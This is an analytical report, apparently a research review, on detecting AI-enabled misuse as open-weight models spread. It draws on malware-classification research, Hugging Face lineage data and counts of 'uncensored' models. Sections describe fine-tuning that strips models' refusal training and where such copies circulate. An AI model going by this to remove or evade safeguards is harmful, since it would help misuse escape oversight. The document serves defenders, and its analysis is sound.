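# Detecting AI-Enabled Misuse as Open-Weight Models Multiply: Evidence from Malware Classification

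## What is being detected, and how antivirus software does it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are all open-weight. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on new data, which produces a fine-tuned model. Most fine-tuning is ordinary work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, to legal drafting and to medical note-taking. The same procedure can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Numerous fine-tuned versions of open-weight models already exist for harmful tasks or with their safeguards disabled, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,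 Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update from three months earlier.

Detectors of AI-enabled misuse are classifiers, programs that label items as malicious or harmless, or as machine-made or human-made. Antivirus companies have been building detectors for a similar problem for much longer. Malware, which is software designed to do harm, is written by people whom nobody supervises and who keep changing it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites machine-learning work on malware from as early as 1995.

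### Four places where misuse can show

When people use a model through a company's website or programming interface, every prompt passes through that company's servers. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 update that the company can inspect the prompts and the model's internal computations, intermediate reasoning and outputs, and can log, filter or block what it finds. Jailbreak detectors, which identify prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, work at this stage.

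A social network or mail provider receives an image, post or message, but never the prompt behind it. Its staff can look for a watermark, a faint pattern that some generators (models that produce images or text) add to their output. They can also read the file's metadata, which may record how it was made, or run a detector trained on statistical differences between human and machine work. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that such detectors have limited success, and that people can tamper with watermarks and metadata or remove them.

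A security product runs on an endpoint, such as a user's computer or phone, and examines programs and what they do. If someone used a model to help write malware, the product can examine the finished program but has no record of the conversation with the model.

On sites that host model files for public download, chiefly Hugging Face and GitHub, the object being inspected is the model itself. These sites can prohibit models modified for harmful purposes in their terms of service and remove them. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a significant barrier to casual users. It is less of a barrier to motivated users, who can find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. Researchers are also developing ways to work out a model's lineage, meaning which models it derives from, when nobody has declared it. A site that could do this reliably could, for instance, identify an anonymous upload as a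 fine-tuned version of a familiar model.

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer receives none of the prompts, reasoning or outputs. The same is largely true when the user rents a cloud machine. The user also decides whether to run any filter, such as a jailbreak detector, alongside the model. The developer cannot fix this later, because nobody can recall released weights or force users to adopt a corrected version. Many people run models locally for good reasons, such as keeping sensitive data off other companies' servers, so local use alone indicates little about intent. Defenders can examine only the outputs that reach a platform or an endpoint, plus the model file if it is on a public site.

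### Made by AI, or harmful

A detector may test whether an AI system made an item or whether the item is harmful. Reports of detectors' accuracy often conflate the two. Bengio and colleagues separate them, listing monitors for harmful output among the safeguards of a deployed product and grouping detectors of AI-made content with the tools for tracing where such content comes from and how it spreads.

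Whether AI produced something matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A fabricated photograph of a real politician deceives people because they take it for a real photograph, so a platform that labels it as synthetic prevents much of the harm. The origin matters much less for a fraudulent email, which works the same way whoever wrote it, and hardly at all for malware.

AI origin can still be evidence of harm if a larger share of harmful items than harmless ones comes from AI. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the two shares. Suppose, for illustration, that AI writes 80% of scam emails and 10% of honest ones. Correctly finding that AI wrote an email then multiplies the odds that it is a scam by 80/10, or eight. If honest correspondents adopt the same tools until AI writes 60% of their email, while the scammers' share stays at 80%, the multiplier falls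 to 80/60, or about 1.3. Even a perfectly accurate detector would then provide little evidence of fraud.

Ordinary use has already grown a long way in that direction. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A high score for detecting origin should therefore not count as a high score for detecting harm, and the gap between the two will probably widen.

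### The antivirus chain

Kaspersky's antivirus systems discovered an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before (*The number of the year*, 2025). Raff and Nicholas report that an expert analyst often needs around 10 hours to characterise a single malicious program. At that rate, each day's files would take five million hours to analyse, or about 625,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Many of the files are near copies of one another, so the real workload would be smaller, but still far more than any company could handle by hand.

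Antivirus vendors arrange automatic detection methods in a chain. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the usual order from vendors' public documentation. The most precise and least resource-intensive methods come first, and a file moves on to the next method only if the current one cannot classify it as malicious or harmless.

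A blocklist holds the hashes of known malicious files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte changes it. Looking up a hash takes very little computation and almost never flags a harmless program, but it recognises only exact copies. A signature describes a pattern found in known malware, such as a characteristic run of bytes, and can match several variants. Raff and Nicholas call signatures labour-intensive for analysts to write and doubt that they can scale as malware multiplies. They also cite a 2017 study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to one machine, so antivirus software constantly encounters files that are not on any list.

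Signatures work as well as they do partly because malware comes in families. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour and usually an origin. Conficker, a family prevalent in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions. A few families account for much of the malware in circulation. In *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware classifiers, 12 families made up 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). Defenders who can recognise those 12 families can catch about a third of these malicious files before running any slower checks.

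**Heuristics.** A heuristic is a rule about suspicious traits. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, describes rules that flag files resembling known malware so that it can catch new threats and modified versions of old ones. These rules also run quickly on the user's device, but they are less precise because a harmless program can have a suspicious trait. Defender also has an emulation engine, which simulates a computer and partly runs the file inside it.

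Emulation is useful against packers, which are tools that compress or encrypt a program and restore it when it runs. Signatures written for the original program may not match the packed file. Joyce and colleagues could name the packer for 99,235 files, about 6% of the malicious files in their dataset. The real share is probably higher, because the names come from antivirus products' reports, which often lack that information. Makers of harmless software also use packers, and Raff and Nicholas note that antivirus products can raise false alarms on packed harmless files at a significantly higher rate. Treating AI-made text as suspect is a similar mistake. In both cases, the detector picks up how somebody produced the item, and people read the result as a finding about what the item does.

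**Classifiers on static features.** Static features are properties that software can read from a file without running it. The EMBER2024 feature set describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size and how often each byte value occurs. One measures entropy, or how random the bytes look, which compression and encryption both raise. Others cover the headers Windows uses to load the program, the certificates used to verify its publisher, and 76 text strings or patterns that may indicate its purpose. Another 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file, since packed or altered programs often fail to parse cleanly. A classifier trained on millions of these descriptions can score a file that wasn't in its training data. Microsoft says the lightweight models on the user's device classify a file within milliseconds.

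The training is partly circular because the labels come from existing antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled their files using VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 such products. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did after a new scan at least 30 days later. They discarded the files in between. Raff and Nicholas object to this widespread practice because the labels carry the antivirus products' blind spots and the discarded files include the hardest and most interesting cases. Accuracy measured on the remaining files will look too high. Joyce and colleagues tried to compensate by adding a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first but enough of them recognised later.

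**Sandbox runs.** When examining a stored file does not show whether it is malicious, a vendor can run the program, usually in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. The vendor records which files the program creates or deletes, which Windows settings it changes, which other programs it interferes with and which network addresses it contacts. This behavior is much harder to hide by repacking the file, though some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. A run also takes minutes, compared with milliseconds for a static classifier, and Kaya and colleagues consider that delay unacceptable for a user waiting to open an attachment.

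Randy Treit's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (Microsoft, 2017) follows one file through these stages. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update. It was Bad Rabbit, newly released ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data and demands payment). Defender rated the file suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service. Models there that used only metadata also rated it suspicious, but without enough confidence to block it, so the service had the user's machine lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network estimated an 81.6% probability that the file was malware. Microsoft had set the default blocking threshold at 90% to avoid stopping legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran.

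Eight more customers were infected while the file ran in a sandbox. A network that combined the static features with the recorded behaviour then scored the file at 90.7%, just over the threshold for blocking, and at 11:31 the service blocked it on a tenth customer's machine. The verdict had taken fourteen minutes, and nine customers had been infected by then. After that, the service could block the file for every connected customer by looking up its hash. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and of a case that ended well for most customers. Microsoft says in the same article that the fastest layers catch the vast majority of malware, but gives no figure.

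**Behavioural detection on the endpoint.** In the final stage of the chain, antivirus software watches programs as they run on the user's machine. Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does, such as the files it opens, the settings it changes and the processes it starts. According to Microsoft, Defender's behaviour engine monitors more than 500 attack techniques, any of which can trigger a closer analysis by models in the cloud. A malicious program has already started by this point, so a correct verdict limits the damage but does not prevent the infection. The product can quarantine the program, delete its files or raise an alert. Learning from this kind of evidence requires telemetry, the records that a security product sends back from the machines it protects, and few academic researchers have any. Most have trained and tested detectors on sandbox recordings instead, and Kaya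 and colleagues found that detectors built that way do far worse on real endpoints.

Putting the fastest stages first saves time and is also safer, because the early methods never run the suspect file. But later stages receive only the files that earlier ones could not decide, and these are harder than average, so miss rates from separate tests cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose a signature engine and a classifier each miss 10% of malware when tested separately on the same broad collection. Together they can miss more than 1%, because the files that slip past signatures tend to be new or disguised, which makes them difficult for the classifier too. If both miss the same files, the combined miss rate is still 10%.

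The files also change from month to month. Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector examines, which makes the detector less accurate unless it is updated. Harmless programs drift as compilers, software libraries and Windows itself change, but Raff and Nicholas explain that malware drifts faster because its developers alter their code to avoid detection. A realistic test therefore has to be time-ordered, meaning that every training item is older than every test item. Joyce and colleagues did this by collecting the same number of files in each of 64 weeks, training on the first 52 weeks and testing on the last 12. A newly released image generator could affect a detector of AI-made images in the same way that a new malware family affects a malware classifier, since the generator's output may look unlike anything in the training data.

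### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the detector catches at that threshold, and the miss rate is the remaining share. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate, a tradeoff Microsoft accepted with its 90% threshold.

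None of these rates gives the chance that a particular alarm is correct, which also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are malicious. For example, if 1,000 of a million items are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
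| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 (about 9%) are correct, so a person checking them by hand would go through eleven or twelve for each real case. Both of the detector's rates sound good, but there are so many harmless items (999,000) that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces 9,990 false alarms.

The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low, and it runs from 0 to 1:

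F1 = 2 × (detection rate × share of alarms correct) / (detection rate + share of alarms correct)

In the example, the detector's F1 is 0.16. If the same detector were tested on a collection that is half malicious and half harmless, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 99% of its alarms would be right and its F1 would rise to 0.97. Research datasets often have roughly that balance. EMBER2024, for example, contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless files in its training and test sets. An F1 score from such a dataset is useful for comparing two detectors on the same files, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms either would raise in use.

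AUC does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive item, such as a malicious file, higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much to be usable. One of the endpoint detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.875 but caught only about half the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They therefore report their main results as the detection rate at that fixed false positive rate.

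Even a 1% false positive rate is high when malicious items are rare. If the detection rate stayed at 95%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless item in a thousand, for half the alarms in the example to be right.

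## Counts of malware families and of open-weight models

A detector can't learn half a million new malicious files a day one by one, but it can recognize most of them if they are variants of programs it has already learned. The number of distinct kinds therefore matters more than the number of files. The usual unit for malware is the family. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, sorted 39.7 million malicious files and found 52,371 family names, about 760 files per name. They also suspect that new families turn up less often as a collection grows. But the family names come from antivirus vendors, who often give the same family different names.

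### From conflicting labels to one family name

When an antivirus product flags a file, it returns a label such as "Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz", which gives a general category, an operating system, a family and a variant. Other vendors use different words in a different order, and change their formats over time. *AVCLASS2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) mentions two attempts to standardise the names, one of them from 1991, and reports that neither was widely adopted.

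Researchers instead use software that works out a file's family name from the labels that many antivirus products give it. AVClass, released in 2016, returns only the family. AVClass2 also extracts the file's general category, its behaviour, and properties such as its packer. Both programs need only the labels, so they can process millions of files without opening them.

AVClass2 first splits each label into words at the punctuation. It ignores the vendor's format, because VirusTotal has used more than a hundred products over the years and any list of formats would soon be out of date. It then looks up each word in a list of rules. "Downldr" and "dloader" both become "downloader", and "finloski" and "fynloski" both become the family name DarkKomet. AVClass2 removes words with no useful content, such as "malicious" and "trojan". Vendors now apply "trojan" to anything they cannot classify more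 precisely, and keeping it would tag 86% of the files that Sebastián and Caballero collected. AVClass2 keeps words that match no rule, because any of them may be the name of a new family.

Next, AVClass2 adds any tags that the remaining words imply. For example, worms spread themselves, so any file tagged "worm" also gets a tag for self-spreading. Finally, AVClass2 counts how many products support each tag and drops any tag that only one product supports. The family name with the most support becomes the file's family.

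Joyce and colleagues use an invented scan report to show why the list of rules matters. Two products label a file Andromeda, one labels it Androm, two label it Gamarue and one labels it Wauchos. All four are names for the same family. A seventh product wrongly labels the file Zbot, and two more give no family. A program that treats every name as separate finds a tie between Andromeda and Gamarue, with two votes each, while one that merges the aliases counts six votes for Andromeda and one for Zbot.

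AVClass2 can learn new aliases by checking which words appear together. For two words a and b, it calculates:

co-occurrence of a with b = files labelled with both a and b / files labelled with a

By default, both words must appear on at least 20 files, and at least 94% of the files with the rarer word must also have the more common one. Sebastián and Caballero give the example of Virut, a family found in one million files, and the general word "virus", found in seven million. If every Virut file is also labeled "virus", the share of Virut files labeled "virus" is 1, and the share of "virus" files labeled Virut is 1/7, or about 0.14. AVClass2 therefore records that Virut is a kind of virus but doesn't treat the words as synonyms.

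If both words are family names, however, AVClass2 merges them even if the ratio is high in only one direction. This can merge a rare family into a common one whose name vendors often give to the same files. ClarAVy, built by Joyce and colleagues, requires a ratio above 0.95 in both directions unless the two names are spelled alike.

The two teams report different error rates for AVClass2's learned rules. Sebastián and Caballero checked 1,163 updates by hand and would have changed 11, or about 1%. When Joyce and colleagues ran the same procedure on about 40 million scan reports, it proposed 4,117 new alias pairs, at least 46% of which wrongly included a variant suffix. The 1% comes from AVClass2's own developers and covers every type of rule, many of them unrelated to aliases. The 46% comes from the developers of a competing program, though they used a much larger collection.

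ClarAVy also counts votes differently. It counts related products that give the same name as one vote, because some antivirus companies license another company's engine or copy its results. It then estimates from the whole collection how often each product mistakes one family for another, and gives more weight to products that are reliable for the family in question.

### Grouping by behaviour

Researchers can also group malware without using vendors' names. In *Beyond Labeling*, Nadeem, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2019) grouped 1,196 samples of financial malware by their network traffic. A security company ran each sample in a sandbox and recorded the traffic. The researchers split it into one-way connections between two addresses and kept the first 20 packets of each. For every packet, they noted the size, the time since the previous packet, and the source and destination ports (numbers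 that identify a service on a computer). The method doesn't require reading the packets' contents, so it also works on encrypted traffic.

To compare two connections, they measured a distance for each of the four features and took the average:

distance = (size + interval + source port + destination port) / 4

They compared sizes and intervals using dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to line up with the other, so that a network delay does not make two similar connections look different. They compared ports by how often each run of three consecutive port numbers occurred. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar connections and discarded those with no clear group. Analysts used a heat map of each cluster to give the cluster a description, such as "port scan". A malware sample's profile is the list of clusters that its connections fall into.

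The result was 18 clusters, many of which contained more than one family. In one, samples from five families carried out the same kind of port scan. A detector that recognises this scan could cover all five families, although it would not reveal who wrote the malware. In another cluster, samples of Zeus Panda and Blackmoon, nominally unrelated families, connected to the same malicious server in the same way. Either someone had mislabelled a sample or the two groups of criminals shared a server.

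Coverage was poor because only 733 of the 8,997 connections were longer than 20 packets, and the algorithm discarded 284 of those. The remaining 449 came from 216 samples, or 18% of the collection. The researchers judged by eye that 8.3% of the clustered connections were in the wrong cluster, compared with 57.5% for an existing method that used averages instead of sequences.

### What one verdict covers

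An expert may need ten hours to characterise a single program, so grouping files first can save a lot of time. An analyst can then study one file from each group and apply its label to the rest. The time saved depends on how many files are in each group and whether they really belong together.

In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) tested four quick ways of grouping Windows programs. Each computes a hash from parts of the file's structure, so two variants can share a hash even if their contents differ. The strictest, peHash, almost never put different families in the same group (precision 0.998), so a label taken from one file would nearly always suit the others. But its recall, which measures how well it brings a family's files together, was only 0.264, so an analyst would have to study many groups to cover one family. Imphash, which compares the lists of functions that programs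 import, had higher recall (0.382) but lower precision (0.866).

Family sizes are also very uneven. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families. The ten largest families make up 52% of the apps, and Godfather alone has 1,173, about a seventh of the collection. Nearly half the families (91) have fewer than ten apps each, so a detector has few examples from which to learn them.

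Files from new families are also hard to recognize as new. In the *MOTIF* study, Joyce and colleagues held back 131 families with only one file each and trained three anomaly detectors on most of the remaining files. One detector flagged none of the new families. The most sensitive one caught 38% of them, but only 23% of its alarms were correct.

### How reliable the names are

Testing a labelling program requires family names that do not come from antivirus products. For *MOTIF*, Joyce and colleagues reviewed thousands of reports from 14 security organisations and found 644 that met their conditions, which included a detailed technical analysis and file hashes. This gave them expert names for 3,095 Windows files from 454 families. They also recorded 968 aliases, including 15 for WannaCry.

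AVClass gave the right family for 46.8% of these files. The researchers also tried a simple majority vote of the products that named a family, a method people in the field had assumed to be highly accurate. The vote was right for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and the other 1,198 had no majority. Researchers usually discard files without a majority, which gives an accuracy of 62.1%, but only 38% of all the files received the right name.

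Earlier tests had been much more encouraging, with AVClass2's F1 scores ranging from 0.74 to 0.95 on five older datasets. But some of those datasets took their reference names from antivirus products, so the tests were partly circular. The scores also measured grouping and did not measure whether the names were right, so a program that gave every member of a family the same wrong name could still get a perfect score. On the *MOTIF* files, AVClass had a grouping precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.67, even though it got fewer than half the names right.

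Better voting can fix only part of this. For 18.6% of the *MOTIF* files, no antivirus product gave the right family, so a program that relies on antivirus labels cannot score above 81.4%. *MOTIF* is harder than the malware most people encounter because nearly a third of its files come from targeted attacks, but leaving those out raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 62.1% to 68.1%.

Later work has tested newer versions of the programs on *MOTIF* and on two other collections. Joyce and colleagues used 9,847 files in 2,755 families from MalPedia, a reference library. *AndroTruth* takes its names from 276 expert reports published between 2016 and 2025. The table gives the share of all files that received the right name.

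| Program | MOTIF | MalPedia | AndroTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVClass (default settings) | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| ClarAVy | 64% | 57% | 60% |

Many of the wrong names are those of related families. ClarAVy gave the name Zeus to 168 MalPedia files from other families, 133 of them from families built on Zeus's source code. Such errors matter less for blocking a file than for working out who is behind an attack. ClarAVy also gives each name a confidence score, and on *MOTIF* about 90% of the names with a score of at least 70% were correct. Joyce and colleagues warn that keeping only these files would again leave out the hardest cases.

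The two programs can agree on a family name that is wrong. Bai and colleagues found 7,243 apps for which both AVClass2 and ClarAVy gave a family name. Both were right for 55.7% of these apps, and both gave the same wrong name for 25.4%, so when they agreed, they were wrong about 31% of the time. Both programs use the same vendors' labels, so a mistake that several vendors share can lead to the same wrong name in both.

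Bai and colleagues then trained existing classifiers on labels from different sources and tested them against the expert names. One, AndMFC, reached 96.7% accuracy after training on expert names and 59.7% after training on ClarAVy's labels. Its grouping score fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.86. The type of error also mattered, because random errors partly cancel out during training while consistent ones teach the classifier the wrong name. On a matched set of apps, AndMFC was 88.1% accurate when the researchers replaced correct names with random wrong ones at ClarAVy's error rate, but 62.2% accurate when trained on ClarAVy's actual labels.

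Experts also disagree about family names. Kaspersky and IBM gave the same app different names, with no sign that one was an alias of the other, so Bai and colleagues excluded it. They excluded only four apps because of such conflicts.

In a 2019 comparison, Nadeem and colleagues found that two sets of family names for the same 1,196 malware samples had only three names in common: Citadel, Gozi and Ramnit. One set came from a security company's own YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise particular malware. The other came from running AVClass on the samples' VirusTotal labels, which gave no family for 101 samples, or 8.4%. Each YARA family corresponded to 4.2 AVClass names on average, while each AVClass name corresponded to only 1.5 YARA families, so some of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the malware. Blackmoon, which made up 74% of the samples, seems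 to include two of the families that AVClass named.

Aliases that ClarAVy missed raise the count of 52,371 by making one family look like several, while a vendor's catch-all name can lower it by grouping several families together. The count is accurate enough to show that there are far fewer families than files, but not to track small changes from year to year.

### Shared collections

All of this research depends on shared collections of malware. Security companies' reports usually give a malicious file's hash but not the file itself, so anyone training a detector has to find a copy elsewhere. Bai and colleagues extracted 8,421 hashes from reports and found all but 245 of the apps in Koodous, a repository of Android software. VirusShare, another repository, supplied the list of 39.7 million files for ClarAVy. VirusTotal provides the antivirus labels and each file's first submission date.

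Those dates show how long expert analysis can take to reach the public. About 29% of the *AndroTruth* apps appeared in a public report within 90 days of their first submission to VirusTotal, but 28% appeared more than a year after it. A vendor may have analysed and blocked an app long before publishing anything about it, but outside researchers can often obtain a file well before they can read an expert analysis of it.

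Hugging Face has a similar role for open-weight models, except that it shares the models themselves. A researcher can download a listed generator and produce as many sample images or texts as a detector needs for training, without waiting for examples to circulate. These samples may differ from what people post, since users choose their own prompts and settings and often edit the results. Researchers also can't produce samples this way from a generator that its owner never uploads.

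### Counting models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. They reconstructed lineage from the tags that uploaders use to identify a model's parent and the method of derivation. A derived model may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a quantised version (compressed to run on smaller machines), an adapter (a small set of added weights) or a merger of several models.

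Following these links back gives a family tree for each original model. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants, and one had many more than the other. Some other lineages on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

The family trees include only the relationships that uploaders declared, so a fine-tuned model looks like a new original if its uploader does not name the parent. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model as separate originals, so Alibaba's Qwen1.5 counts as several families even though one company released them together. Counting family trees would therefore exaggerate the number of independent origins.

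Downloads are concentrated in a few models, much as malware activity is concentrated in a few families. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these received 97.6% of all downloads. The top 2,875 models, about 0.15%, received 49.6%. A detector trained on output from the most popular generators might therefore cover much of what people use. But downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone runs. Someone who wants to avoid detection could also choose an obscure model.

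New kinds of model often start new family trees. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same census to study models that process both images and text. About 60% of them had no recorded parent, though the true share without a parent is probably lower because some uploaders did not declare one. Among fine-tuned models with a known parent, 94.5% came from another image-and-text model and 4.7% from a text-only model. Three parents accounted for nearly half of the links between image-and-text models. If this pattern is general, anyone tracking new capabilities could learn a lot from watching a few new original models.

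### Models with their safeguards removed

Most of these 1.86 million models are irrelevant to misuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts those modified to remove their safety training. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything published by 15 accounts known for such models. It found 17,727 candidates uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of these as false positives, leaving 12,360 repositories (the pages that hold a model's or dataset's files).

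| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Mergers with other models | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

Fewer than a third of the repositories are originals, and there are about 2.4 compressed copies per original. More than a thousand accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs points out that copies elsewhere usually survive such removals.

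Producers also start from a small number of base models. Meta's Llama made up 52% of the repositories that 10a Labs could trace to a particular Western base model, and Qwen made up 80% of those traced to a Chinese one. Originals are being added faster, up from about 89 a month over the first 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Text from thousands of new models derived from Llama and Qwen might be much easier to detect as AI-made than text from the same number of unrelated models, provided that the derived models write like their base models.

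The total could overstate or understate the number of distinct models. It counts repositories, so identical weights uploaded twice count twice. But the search would miss a model whose name and description contain none of the terms, unless it belonged to one of the 15 accounts. It also could not find private copies, models shared only through other channels, or models Hugging Face had already removed. People planning serious misuse have good reason to keep their models private, so the models of most concern may be the least likely to appear.

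The count also does not measure how people use the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend them and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group of these was general chatbots, at 37% of all applications.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The number of modified models is more worrying for defenders because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

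The institute gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and analysing programs without their source code. Eighteen tasks suited someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

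AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. An attack on one simulated company network of about 20 machines required 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because AISI has few such networks and a model can stall because it plans poorly as well as because it lacks security skill. The networks also had no active defenders.

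AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real delay may be slightly shorter. But the comparison does not show that open models will keep pace. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and neither open model had matched them. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, but it gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare before models that nobody can monitor or withdraw have similar abilities.

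### Is a lineage like a malware family?

Malware families and model lineages both group items by common origin. An antivirus product examines the malicious program, which is a member of the family, whereas a detector of AI-made text examines a model's output rather than the model. The comparison is closest on sites such as Hugging Face, where the model file can be inspected directly.

An analyst who recognises a file's malware family also knows that the file is harmful, because the family consists of malicious programs. But a lineage of open-weight models can include both ordinary tools and models with their safeguards removed, so an analyst cannot simply apply a verdict on one model to its relatives.

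Members of a malware family share source code, but their files don't necessarily look alike, as the low recall of peHash shows. Fine-tuned models start with their parent's weights, and further training changes them. Laufer and colleagues compared the words in models' Hugging Face records, counting rare words more heavily, and found that records of models from the same family tree were more similar than those of random pairs.

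Fine-tuned models resembled other models with the same parent more than they resembled the parent itself. The opposite would be expected if each model changed at random. Developers who fine-tune a model tend to change it in similar ways, for example by reducing the number of languages it supports. The stated task also differed between parent and child in 23% of cases, so a descendant may produce a different kind of output.

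These comparisons used the records and accompanying documentation, not the models' outputs. Some of the similarity may come from the software used to upload models, since about 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Cebrian's study also relied on recorded tasks and parent models, so neither study shows that shared descent makes outputs recognisable. Testing that would require training a detector on an original model's output, then comparing its detection rate on fine-tuned descendants with its rate on unrelated models of similar size and purpose.

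## Malware detectors tested on later malware

For a long time, most malware researchers shuffled their files instead of testing detectors in time order. In tenfold cross-validation, a common method, researchers split a collection at random into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The method works well if future files resemble past ones.

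Random ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a detector on each tenth of a collection after training it on the rest, overstates how well the detector will handle new malware, because malicious files come in families. If a test file has nine relatives in the collection, the chance that all nine land in the same tenth as the file is about one in a billion, so the detector has almost certainly trained on a close relative. A detector in use won't have trained on any member of a family that first appears next month.

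### What dates did to two Android detectors

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 129,728 Android apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive that records a date for each app. About 10% of the apps (12,735) were malicious, which was roughly the average of estimates for Android as a whole, ranging from 6% to 18.8%. The researchers labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and left out apps flagged by only one to three. They stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle.

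The table below gives the F1 scores of two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, when 10% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious. DREBIN checks an app for a long list of static features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code, then adds up the learned weights of those it finds. MaMaDroid summarises the pattern of calls between an app's functions as a table of probabilities, which it passes to a set of decision trees.

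| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (tenfold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the test in the last row resembles real use. DREBIN's score in that test was about a third lower than in cross-validation, and MaMaDroid's was more than half lower. Both detectors did better on older apps than on newer ones, since a detector trained on one variant of an old malware family will probably recognise others.

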